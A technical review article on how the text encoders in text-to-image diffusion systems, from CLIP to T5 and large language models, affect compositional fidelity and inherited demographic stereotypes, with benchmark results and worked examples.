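# Replacing CLIP text encoders with T5 or large language models in text-to-image systems

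## What a text encoder does and what changing it could change

A text-to-image system produces a picture from a written prompt. Most of these systems join two neural networks that developers train separately. The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers called vectors, and the image model starts from random noise and turns it into an image that matches those vectors. Stable Diffusion, which popularized the technique after its open release in 2022, took its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. Imagen, which Google presented the same year, used the encoder of T5, a language model trained only on text. Later systems used both CLIP and T5, and since about 2024 many developers have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of network behind chatbots, as text encoders.

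Developers made these changes mainly to get images that follow the prompt more closely. But a text encoder also brings patterns from its training data, and some of them concern details the prompt doesn't specify. For example, the prompt "a botanist" does not mention gender, but the picture will usually show one. A new encoder could therefore change how accurately the image follows the prompt, how the system fills in unspecified details, or both.

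### From prompt to image

Take the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere". In the notation of Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, slightly simplified, the whole system is

$$x = g(f(u), \epsilon)$$

where $u$ is the prompt, $f$ the text encoder, $g$ the image model, $\epsilon$ random noise and $x$ the finished image. Fresh noise gives a different image for the same prompt. All information about the prompt reaches the image model through $f(u)$. (Where the encoder is an LLM, $f$ usually has a second input, a fixed instruction known as the system prompt.)

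The encoder first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 entries and T5's has 32,000. The seven words of the cube prompt are common enough that each is probably one token; a rare word would split into several. The encoder looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the sequence through a stack of self-attention layers, which repeatedly replace each vector with a weighted average of others in the sequence. By the last layer, the vector at "cube" can also encode that the cube is red. The final vectors, one for each token, are the text embeddings.

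The design of the image model in Stable Diffusion comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A separate network first compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent. Training then adds a random amount of noise to the latent and adjusts the image model to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the embeddings of the image's caption:

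$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, f(u)) \rVert^2\right]$$

To generate an image, the system starts with pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps, and converts the clean latent to pixels in a single pass.

The text enters through cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each location in the partly generated image supplies a query (a row of $Q$), and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The length of a query is $d$. The softmax turns the match between a query and each key into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. A patch where the cube is taking shape can give most of its weight to "red" and "cube". If too much weight goes to "blue", the cube comes out blue. According to *Principles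 and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Stable Diffusion repeats this operation at several resolutions, and its image model has about 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million for the text encoder.

Developers usually freeze the text encoder, which means it doesn't change while the image model trains. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Imagen, gives a practical reason for this. Developers can compute the embeddings of all captions in advance, so the encoder adds almost no computation during training. Freezing also means that the image model has to adapt to the encoder's vectors. The matrices that turn text embeddings into keys and values are part of the image model, as is everything it has learned about how a cube looks.

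The image model in both Stable Diffusion and Imagen was a U-Net, a mainly convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture used in language models. The transformer processes the latent as a sequence of small patches. By 2025 these diffusion transformers had displaced the U-Net in advanced systems, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025).

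With cross-attention, the text embeddings stay fixed as the image model uses them. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) instead put text vectors and image patches into one sequence and let each attend to the other, with separate weights for text and image. This joint attention updates the text vectors from layer to layer, so the image model can do some of the interpretation of the sentence itself. It may do much of that interpretation, since *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) finds that diffusion transformers often use little from the encoder beyond word meanings and word order.

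Many systems add a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. Imagen adds one to the signal for the current noise level, and Stable Diffusion 3 uses one to rescale and shift activations throughout the network. A pooled vector acts on the whole image at once, so it is poorly suited to making one region red and another blue. Esser and colleagues also supply the token vectors because, they argue, the pooled vector keeps only coarse information.

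Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 both have CLIP and T5 encoders but use them differently. Stable Diffusion 3 joins token vectors from both encoders into one sequence, whereas FLUX.1 takes its token vectors from T5 alone and uses CLIP only for the pooled embedding, according to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025).

The last piece of machinery is classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, delete the conditioning information from a random share of training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with it and without it. (For Imagen, Saharia and colleagues give 10% as an example of that share.) During generation the system makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

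$$\tilde{\epsilon} = w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $c$ stands for the text embeddings and $w$ for the guidance weight. At $w=1$, guidance is off. (This is Imagen's convention; the $w$ in Ho and Salimans's formula is smaller by one.) Larger values push the combined prediction past the ordinary prediction for the prompt, further from the prediction made without a prompt. They also reduce the variety of the outputs. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) calls the method standard for conditional generation and links it to the long-standing trade-off between diversity and fidelity.

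### How the encoders learn, and from what

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. One network turns each image into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. The training step then computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, for all $N \times N$ image-caption combinations, which number more than a billion. The contrastive loss raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones.

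The vector for "a botanist" must therefore be close to the vectors of images that web pages caption that way. Anything those images have in common, including the apparent gender of the people in them, can affect the text vector. But the vector needs only enough information to distinguish its caption from the others in the batch, which affects how word order is encoded.

CLIP's training loss directly uses only one text vector, the one at the end-of-caption token, which also serves as CLIP's pooled embedding. The loss sets no separate targets for the other token vectors, which Stable Diffusion relies on. Long, detailed prompts also exceed CLIP's input limit, which is 76 tokens according to Radford and colleagues and 77 according to *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025).

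In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) train T5 by removing 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, putting a numbered placeholder in each gap, and having the model supply the missing text. For example, they remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week". The encoder half of the network processes the incomplete sentence, and the other half writes the missing words. Image generators keep only the encoder, which has about 4.7 billion parameters in the largest version, T5-XXL.

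Attention in T5's encoder runs in both directions, so the vector at "red" can reflect the word "cube" after it. T5 was trained only on text, about 750 gigabytes of English from an April 2019 web crawl. Filters removed, among other things, every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. T5 can learn from this text that botanists study plants, and which pronouns English-language pages use for botanists.

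Most of the LLMs that have since been used in image generation are decoder-only, meaning they have a single stack of layers that learns to predict the next token. Their attention is causal, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the cube prompt, the vector at "red" is the same whether "cube" or "coat" follows. The vector at "cube" can reflect "red" but not "sphere", and only the vector at "sphere" can reflect the whole phrase. CLIP's text encoder has the same restriction, but T5's does not. Some LLMs are trained further to follow instructions or to produce embeddings for search, and Wang and colleagues test both kinds alongside models without this further training.

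Vision-language models are language models extended to accept images as well as text. *DiTailed* (2026) notes that Qwen-Image, a 2025 system, takes its text embeddings from one. Unlike text-only language models, these encoders have been trained on images, though in a different way from CLIP.

### Accuracy on what the prompt states, habit on what it omits

Compositional fidelity is how well an image matches the objects, attributes, counts and relations stated in the prompt. An image for "a red cube on a blue sphere" should show one red cube on top of one blue sphere. Systems of a few years ago often failed at this. *A Survey of Diffusion Based Image Generation Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows three systems' attempts at "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Karlo, an open system, left out the red cube. DeepFloyd IF, an open system modelled on Imagen, drew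 both cubes but arranged them wrongly.

An inherited association is a pattern in how the system fills in details that the prompt leaves open. *A Friendly Face* (2023) calls such prompts "visually under-specified" and compares, for instance, portraits of "a threatening person" and "a friendly person" for skin colour, gender and age. Its results were inconsistent across three generators popular at the time. The prompt "a botanist" is also visually under-specified.

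Fidelity can be scored on a single image, by comparing $x$ with $u$, but an association is a property of the distribution of images that one prompt yields as the noise varies. A picture of a male botanist matches the prompt as well as a picture of a female one, so a system that draws only men can have a perfect fidelity score, and the skew becomes visible only over many images.

A system's demographic skew can therefore change while its compositional accuracy stays nearly the same, as Park and colleagues found with Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, which both encode the prompt with a language or vision-language model. They left the model weights unchanged and replaced the fixed system prompt with an instruction that the language model writes for each prompt to counter stereotyped completions. Demographic skew, measured as distance from an even split, fell at every level of prompt complexity. Scores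 on GenEval, a test of compositional fidelity, barely changed, going from 0.877 to 0.874 for Qwen-Image and from 0.785 to 0.784 for SANA1.5. GenEval's prompts mostly name everyday objects, so these scores are better evidence about accuracy on objects than about how faithfully the new instruction preserves detailed prompts about people. It is equally conceivable that a new encoder could improve accuracy on objects and leave demographic skew unchanged.

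Researchers measure fidelity in several ways, and the choice of measure affects how much better one encoder appears than another. DrawBench, which Saharia and colleagues introduced with Imagen, has 200 prompts in 11 categories such as colours, counts and spatial relations. Human raters compare eight images from each of two systems and choose which set matches the prompt better and which set looks better. GenEval is automatic. It uses an object detector to find the objects named in a short prompt, then checks their number, colour and position.

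GenAI-Bench has 1,600 prompts labelled by the skills they test, including attributes, counting, comparison and negation. The generated images are usually scored with VQAScore, the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o as that model because the original one did not separate similar systems well enough.

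CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the prompt. It takes little compute, but Saharia and colleagues point out that CLIP is ineffective at counting. A score based on CLIP is also not well suited to testing whether another encoder improves on CLIP. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, but FID doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt. Neither measure was designed to detect the botanist's gender. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which both measures disagree with human judgement on complex prompts, and report the same from their own observations.

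### Where an association can come from

The encoder's pretraining is one possible source of gender bias in generated images. The link is more direct for CLIP, which learned its text vectors together with images, than for T5 or an LLM. If the training text refers to botanists mostly as "he", the vector for "botanist" may share features with the vectors for words about men. An image model that has learned what to draw for those features could then draw a man.

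The image-caption data used to train the image model can also introduce gender bias, even if the encoder contributes none. Suppose that $f$ gives "botanist" a vector that contains no information about gender. The image model still learns from thousands of captioned pictures what tends to appear with that vector. If most of those pictures show men, the training loss rewards the model for generating men.

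In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how much such data matter. They labelled the perceived gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people detected in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and counted how often each gender appears with particular words. A linear fit on those counts predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the collection. This is strong evidence that training data cause bias, but it is less informative about which part of Stable Diffusion is responsible, because the text encoder and the image model both learned from captioned web images and either could have picked up the imbalance.

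The last source of associations is what developers do after the main training. Zhang and colleagues list two common steps: tuning the image model towards pictures that people prefer, and rewriting the user's prompt before encoding it. Preference tuning could favour one look for a botanist over another. A rewriter that expands "a botanist" into a paragraph may add an age or a gender, which the encoder and image model would then render faithfully even though the user didn't write it. The survey discusses both steps as ways to improve quality and reports no measurements of their effect on associations.

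Guidance can magnify an association from any of these origins, though it is not an origin itself. Suppose, as an idealised case, that men make up 60% of the people in images captioned "a botanist" and half of the people in the training images overall. According to the formula that inspired guidance, the ratio of men to women among the generated botanists is then $1.5^{w}$. Without guidance ($w=1$) the share of men is 60%, as in the data. At $w=2$ it is 69%, and at $w=7$ about 94%. Real networks will not follow these figures because, as Ho and Salimans stress, a guided prediction does not in general correspond to the exact classifier that the calculation assumes. The example still shows the direction of the effect, which does not depend on the encoder. Guidance also affects fidelity. Wang and colleagues found that the guidance weight shifts VQAScore considerably, potentially more than the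 choice of text encoder does, so they held it at 7.0 for every model.

Two finished systems usually differ in encoder, image model, training images, later tuning and guidance, so a difference in how they depict botanists could come from any of these. An encoder swap changes the text encoder and keeps the image model's design and training data the same. It takes a lot of computation because an image model trained on one encoder's vectors has to be retrained to use another's. Each model in Wang and colleagues' study took about seven days to train on 32 high-end processors. If the botanists change after a swap, the encoder is responsible, but not necessarily because it carries a stereotype of its own. The image model receives captions only as the encoder's vectors, so a new encoder can also change which patterns the model learns from the same pictures.

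## 2021–2022: CLIP's trouble with composition and Imagen's switch to T5

In early 2022, the text encoder in a text-to-image system was usually trained on captioned images. Developers either trained one from scratch along with the image model, as OpenAI did for GLIDE in 2021, or reused CLIP's text encoder. CLIP was convenient because OpenAI had published the trained networks and the text encoder was small. There was also a theoretical argument for using it. An encoder trained to match text with images may represent what the things described look like, as Saharia and colleagues acknowledge in their case for T5.

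Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built OpenAI's DALL-E 2 around the vector space that CLIP's two networks share. A network called the prior reads the caption $y$ and generates a CLIP image embedding $z_i$, the kind of vector that CLIP's image encoder would produce for a fitting picture. A second network, the decoder, turns that vector into the picture $x$:

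$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z_i, y)\,P(z_i \mid y)$$

The shared space also made editing possible. Ramesh and colleagues took the difference between the text vectors for "a photo of lion cub" and "a photo of an adult lion", moved an image's embedding in that direction, and decoded the result into a picture of a cub. They could also skip the prior and give the decoder a text vector instead of an image vector. The results were reasonable but worse, with an FID of 16.55 compared with 7.99 for the full system. A decoder trained on text vectors from the start scored 9.16. Human raters preferred the full system to this decoder 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% for match to the caption. Both figures have a margin of error of 3.1 points, so the second preference is barely distinguishable from a tie.

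Ramesh and colleagues expected CLIP to miss variable binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which object. They kept GLIDE's text pathway alongside the CLIP embedding, hoping it would learn what CLIP had missed, but it helped little.

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP more directly. It has no prior, and its image model attends to the text encoder's token vectors. Version 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14, and version 2.1 uses the one from CLIP ViT-H/14 (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, *Magnet*, 2024).

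### Why CLIP's training tolerates scrambled captions

CLIP's contrastive loss asks, for each image $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, how well the true caption stands out from the rest:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}}}$$

$S_{ij}$ is the rescaled cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. (A matching term does the same for each caption across the images.) Suppose a text encoder ignores word order, so "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere" get the same vector. If both captions are in the batch, they contribute equal terms to the sum, so the fraction cannot exceed one half and the loss cannot fall below $\log 2$ (about 0.69). If the rearranged caption is absent, the loss can approach zero. Even a batch of 32,768 web captions rarely contains two with the same words in a different order, so ignoring word order adds almost nothing to the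 loss.

CLIP's developers chose their method partly because it let the model learn less about each sentence. Radford and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the exact words of each image's caption. It learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only a bag of words, meaning the caption's words without their order. Word order is mostly unhelpful for naming the object in a photograph. Replacing bag-of-words prediction with the contrastive loss made learning another four times more efficient.

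*Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), a benchmark study of CLIP's design, found similar evidence when it varied the number of layers in the text encoder and measured accuracy on ImageNet without further training. With CLIP's own loss, accuracy was 34.2% with three layers, 34.3% with six and 32.8% with the usual twelve. When training included additional kinds of supervision, twelve layers did best at 45.0%, though six reached 44.3%. ImageNet labels are short names, so this doesn't measure composition, but it does show that a deeper text encoder trained with CLIP's loss alone brought little benefit on the task for which CLIP was most often praised.

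Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested the argument on retrieval, the task of matching images to captions and captions to images. They used 5,000 captioned everyday photographs from COCO and 1,000 from the similar Flickr30k. When they shuffled the words of every caption, most models lost only a little accuracy. Cutting the images into strips or nine squares and shuffling those had a similarly small effect. Contrastive training optimises for this same task, so a model can do well in training without learning how the objects in a scene relate to each other.

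### Winoground and the bag-of-words tests

CLIP's training batches lacked captions that rearranged the same words, so a benchmark for composition has to supply them. For *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), four expert annotators wrote 400 pairs of captions, each pair using the same words in a different order, and found a photograph for each caption. One pair is "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb".

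A model assigns a matching score to each of the four image-caption combinations. It earns the text score if, for each image, the right caption scores higher than the wrong one, and the image score if, for each caption, the right image scores higher than the wrong one. The group score requires both. A model scoring at random would earn the text score a quarter of the time and the group score a sixth of the time, because the group score requires both correct pairings to outscore both incorrect ones, which happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings.

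| Winoground (%) | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Random scores | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| VinVL, best group score of any model | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |

CLIP's results depend on the kind of swap. On the 233 pairs that exchange relational words such as verbs, adjectives or prepositions, its text score was 22.75%, slightly below chance. On the 26 pairs that change both objects and relations, it scored 80.77%, above the human raters' 76.92%. But those captions are among the shortest and least compositional in the set. "Presenting the watch" and "watching the present", for example, contain different words, so a reader could tell them apart without considering word order.

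Winoground is a hard test of CLIP, but it tests the text encoder less directly. CLIP's image score is far below chance, which happens when the same photograph scores higher for both captions. Thrush and colleagues suggest that the image encoders may be too weak to tell similar photographs apart. Some examples also require more than composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of Winoground examples need complex reasoning about the image and text, and 12.5% contain unusual or almost ungrammatical wording.

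Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger benchmark with simpler cases, called ARO (attribution, relation and order). Its relation and attribution tests use annotated photographs from the Visual Genome collection, each cropped to the two objects concerned. The relation test has 23,937 cases covering 48 relations, in which the model must score "the horse is eating the grass" above "the grass is eating the horse". The attribution test has 28,748 cases with swapped properties, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". In two further tests, the model must pick out a COCO or Flickr30k caption from four scrambled versions of it.

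CLIP got 63% of the relation cases and 62% of the attribution cases right, where guessing gives 50%. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues averaged over relations, CLIP's accuracy was 56% for spatial relations and 61% for verbs. It did better relative to chance on the scrambled captions, scoring 46% on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, where guessing gives 20%. But many of the scrambled captions are nonsense that a reader of English would reject without seeing the picture.

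They then changed the training batches but kept the contrastive loss. For each caption they generated a false one by swapping nouns, adjectives, verbs or phrases, and they added photographs that closely resembled the original image. Because every image now has a rearranged caption in the batch, the loss of an encoder that ignores word order cannot fall below 0.69, by the calculation above. The model fine-tuned this way on COCO, called NegCLIP, improved on all four tests.

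| ARO accuracy | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attribution | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| COCO order | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Flickr30k order | 20% | 59% | 91% |

Some of this gain may be specific to the tests, since the false captions in training resemble those in the evaluation. But NegCLIP is still good evidence that CLIP's difficulty comes largely from the captions it was trained to tell apart, and that contrastive training can teach word order if telling the captions in a batch apart requires it. BLIP, another model in the study, was also trained partly with a contrastive loss, and it scored 88% on attribution. It is therefore too strong to conclude that contrastive encoders can't represent composition.

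Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculate that Imagen did better on compositional prompts because its text encoder was a language model. Their tests, like Winoground, use only CLIP's end-of-text vector. Stable Diffusion also receives the other token vectors, which could in principle preserve information that the end-of-text vector loses.

### Attribute binding inside the embeddings

Zhuang and colleagues encoded 60 familiar objects with and without each of seven colours and measured how far the colour moved the noun's token vector. The shift for "chair" was similar for every colour, but the shift for "sheep" differed greatly between black and white, and "blue" moved "apple" in an unusual way. They call this uneven effect attribute bias. It was strongest for objects with a typical colour, such as bananas, and stronger in the word vectors than in the end-of-text vector. They suspect this is because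 CLIP's loss gives the word vectors no target of their own. CLIP's causal attention can't be the whole explanation, because the adjective normally comes first in English, so the vector at "apple" can already reflect "blue".

Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text token. The prompt "red chair" becomes one start token, two word tokens, one end-of-text token and 73 padding tokens. Because the padding comes last, each padding token's vector can reflect the whole prompt, and the image model attends to these vectors as well as to those of the words.

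Zhuang and colleagues tested which vectors carry the colour by replacing some of them with vectors from the same prompt without its colour word. They always kept the colour word's own vector. When they replaced only the noun's vector, the colour still appeared in the image. When they replaced the end-of-text and padding vectors, the images looked realistic but lost the colour if the combination was unusual, as in "black sheep" or "blue apple". So for these prompts the colour came mainly from vectors that summarise the whole prompt. In prompts with two objects, such as a bird and a car, the word vectors drew attention from separate parts of the image, while the padding vectors drew it from overlapping parts. Zhuang and colleagues attribute leaking colours and merged objects to this overlap. Their evidence is a small number of attention maps, which support the explanation but don't establish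 it.

Their correction is a stronger test, because it changes the text embeddings and leaves the image model alone. For each object $E$ with its proper attribute, they compute how the attribute moves the noun's vector outside the prompt, and do the same for the attributes that belong to other objects. They then adjust the vector in the prompt:

$$\hat{c}_E = c_E + \alpha\, v^{\text{pos}} - \beta\, v^{\text{neg}}$$

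Here $v^{\text{pos}}$ is the shift towards the right attribute, $v^{\text{neg}}$ is the shift towards a wrong one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set their strengths. Because a shift estimated from one noun can be unreliable, Zhuang and colleagues average it over five similar nouns. They tested this on 240 prompts that each join two coloured objects, with ten images per prompt. Human annotators' score for correct attributes rose from 59.1 with plain Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 74.0, while their score for whether the objects were present rose only from 65.8 to 68.6. So at least part of the binding problem lies in the embeddings and can be reduced there. The remaining errors could come from either network, and Zhuang and colleagues report that the adjusted system still placed objects wrongly.

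Some of these failures look like inherited associations. Stable Diffusion drew green broccoli when asked for black broccoli, and yellow bananas when asked for blue ones. When the embeddings convey a stated attribute only weakly, the image model can fall back on the usual one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a case in which DALL-E was asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting and instead showed someone in the audience as disabled. When the prompt said "a blonde woman" instead, the leader was blonde. An encoder that binds attributes more reliably could prevent such errors when the prompt states a detail that goes against the stereotype, but it would not necessarily change the gender of "a botanist" when the prompt doesn't specify one.

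### Imagen's encoder experiments

Google's Imagen paper, published in May 2022, compared text encoders directly. Saharia and colleagues argued that language models should help with complicated prompts because they are trained on far more text than captioned-image collections contain and are usually much larger than CLIP's text encoder.

The Imagen team began with small image models, which had 300 million parameters and generated 64 × 64 pixel images. They trained a version with each of eight frozen text encoders: two sizes of BERT, five sizes of T5, and the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses. BERT is an earlier Google language model that learned to fill in masked words from about 20 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles and books, and its largest version has 340 million parameters. For CLIP, they used the vectors from the second-to-last layer. This was sensible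 because the last layer combines those vectors into the end-of-text vector, so the loss shapes them at least indirectly.

Saharia and colleagues compared these models on COCO captions at 13 guidance weights between 1 and 10. They used CLIP score to measure how well images matched the prompt and FID to measure image quality. Larger language models generally gave better results, and larger versions of T5 did better on both measures, but even the largest, T5-XXL, only matched CLIP.

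COCO captions are probably too easy to reveal much difference between text encoders. In a separate evaluation of the finished Imagen, human raters scored how well 200 COCO captions described the images, with 100 for "yes", 50 for "somewhat" and 0 for "no". Imagen's pictures averaged 91.4 and the original photographs 91.9, so a better encoder would have almost no room to improve the score.

The Imagen team also compared the encoders on DrawBench, a harder set of prompts. Their 300-million-parameter models did poorly on it, so they trained two models with a billion parameters each, one using T5-XXL and the other using CLIP. In all 11 categories, each judged by 25 raters, the raters preferred the T5-XXL model's images for how well they matched the prompt. Overall, they also preferred its images for quality, but by a smaller margin.

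This was a real encoder swap and an unusually careful one for its time, but it had limits. DrawBench has only about 18 prompts per category, and the team that built Imagen wrote or selected them. Saharia and colleagues screened out unreliable raters for the COCO evaluation but not for DrawBench.

Saharia and colleagues' most noted finding was that moving to larger T5 encoders improved the images more than enlarging the U-Net from 300 million to 2 billion parameters. They trained each U-Net for 400,000 steps. The two increases were not matched in parameters or computation, so the result does not show which gives more improvement for the same increase in either. It did give developers a practical reason to use a larger encoder, since a frozen encoder adds little computation to training. DALL-E 2 had relied mainly on one CLIP vector, but in another of the Imagen experiments, letting the image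 model attend to all the token vectors worked noticeably better than giving it a single pooled vector.

Comparisons of finished systems gave more mixed results. Raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for match to the prompt in 7 of the 11 categories, and to GLIDE in 8. Imagen's lead over DALL-E 2 was considerable for colours and positions, but the systems also differ in architecture, training data and guidance. GLIDE's text encoder had neither CLIP's training nor T5's, yet GLIDE assigned colours to objects considerably better than DALL-E 2. DALL-E 2's reliance on a CLIP image embedding may therefore have mattered as much for colours as its lack of a large language model.

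### Training objective or size?

Saharia and colleagues concluded that language models encode complex, compositional prompts better than contrastively trained encoders do. This holds for the two encoders they compared on DrawBench, T5-XXL and CLIP, but the experiment doesn't show that the kind of training made the difference, because the encoders also differ in other ways. T5-XXL has nearly 40 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion's text encoder, was trained on much more text, and uses bidirectional attention.

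The smaller T5 models are evidence against the general claim. If T5 improved with size and its largest version only matched CLIP on COCO, the versions closer to CLIP in size presumably did worse than CLIP. This suggests that text-only training had no advantage at equal size for simple captions. The question remained unresolved for complex prompts, because the DrawBench comparison included no smaller T5 and no contrastively trained encoder with billions of parameters.

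T5-XXL's lead over CLIP on DrawBench extended to rare words such as "octothorpe" and to misspelled prompts, which involve little composition. This suggests that its advantage did not come only from better handling of word order, which should help mainly in categories such as positions ("a car on the left of a bus") or conflicting interactions ("a horse riding an astronaut"). Exposure to more text, and the capacity to retain it, seem a more natural explanation for the wins on rare words and misspellings than the training objective.

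The effects of a text encoder's size and its training objective may not be fully separable either. The depth test on CLIP suggests that a larger text encoder has little more to learn from a contrastive loss with ordinary batches, at least for recognising objects. But a model trained to predict missing words can keep improving by learning more about how sentences work. The objective may therefore matter because it lets a larger encoder learn more. This explanation fits the results, but nobody had tested it by training a very large text encoder with NegCLIP's rearranged captions and using it in an image model.

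None of the encoder comparisons measured associations, such as those between professions and gender. Saharia and colleagues reported from a preliminary check that Imagen tended to draw professions according to Western gender stereotypes, but they had no matching figures for the version with CLIP. The 2022 results therefore support a claim only about fidelity, and later work narrowed that claim. eDiff-I, an Nvidia system from the same year, used CLIP and T5 together, and more recent experiments suggest that a diffusion transformer can infer much of a prompt's structure itself.

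## 2022–2025: Stereotypes traced to the CLIP text encoder

The first encoder comparisons did not measure stereotypes, but other researchers were studying them in systems that used CLIP. From 2022 onwards, several groups concluded that the stereotypes in generated images come largely from the text encoder. Their evidence is good for unusual prompts and much weaker for common ones such as "a nurse". Some theory helps explain why the two kinds of prompt should differ.

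### What an ideal image model takes from its encoder

This argument is reasoning from the training loss, not an experimental result. The squared error is smallest when the predicted noise equals the average noise over all training examples with the same noisy latent, step number and text embeddings:

$$\epsilon^*(z_t, t, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon \mid z_t, t, f(u) = c\right]$$

Without guidance, an image model that reached this optimum would generate images in the same proportions as the training images with that embedding. If the encoder gives every caption a different embedding, knowing $f(u)$ is the same as knowing $u$, so the proportions depend only on the training images. If developers switched to another encoder that also keeps captions distinct, and retrained the image model to the optimum, the share of women among the generated nurses would not change, even if only one of the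 encoders placed "nurse" close to "woman". The same is true with guidance, because neither of the two predictions it combines depends on the encoder.

The encoder does matter if it represents different prompts the same way. In a hypothetical training set, 900 of the 1,000 images captioned "nurse" show women, as do 100 of the 500 captioned "surgeon". If an encoder gave both words the same vector, the image model could not distinguish them, and 67% of the people it generated for either word would be women. An encoder is unlikely to give the two words exactly the same vector, but very similar vectors can have nearly the same effect.

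The encoder also matters for rare prompts. An image model that has seen few examples of a prompt has to generalise from captions with similar embeddings, and the encoder determines which captions those are. A simple formula for this treats the model as if it had added $k$ images from neighbouring captions to the $n$ images of the prompt itself:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n p + k q}{n + k}$$

Here $p$ is the share of women in the prompt's own images, $q$ is the share in the neighbours' images, and $\hat{p}$ is the share the model generates. In this example, $k$ is 50 and the two prompts are "nurse" and "farrier" (someone who shoes horses). "Farrier" appears only twice in the training data, once with a woman and once with a man. For simplicity, $q$ is 10% for both words with encoder A and 70% for both with encoder B.

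| Invented example | Training images | Women in them | Women generated, encoder A | Women generated, encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1,000 | 90% | 86% | 89% |
| Farrier | 2 | 50% | 12% | 69% |

Changing the encoder shifts the figure for nurses by three points and the figure for farriers by almost sixty. Real image models don't add a fixed number of neighbouring images, and most web captions are unique sentences, so models learn even common words from many different contexts. But the example shows that we should expect an encoder's associations to have the most influence where image data are scarce.

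The argument applies only if the image model is retrained for each encoder. If someone edits the encoder without retraining the image model, the image model receives different vectors for the same prompt, and its pictures can change regardless of how many nurses were in its training images. Some of the best-known evidence against CLIP comes from such edits.

### Foreign characters as cultural cues

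In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) studied prompts containing homoglyphs, which are characters that look alike but have different Unicode codes. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look identical to a reader, but a text encoder receives three different inputs.

DALL-E 2 generated women of various backgrounds for the prompt "A photo of an actress". Replacing the "o" in "of" with a lookalike from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script produced faces, clothing and jewellery that matched stereotypes of the corresponding culture. Replacing the "A" in "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek A gave traditional Greek architecture, and two of the four images resembled Athens. The Scandinavian letter Å produced cities by the water. Each altered word was an article or a preposition, which contributes almost nothing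 to what the prompt describes.

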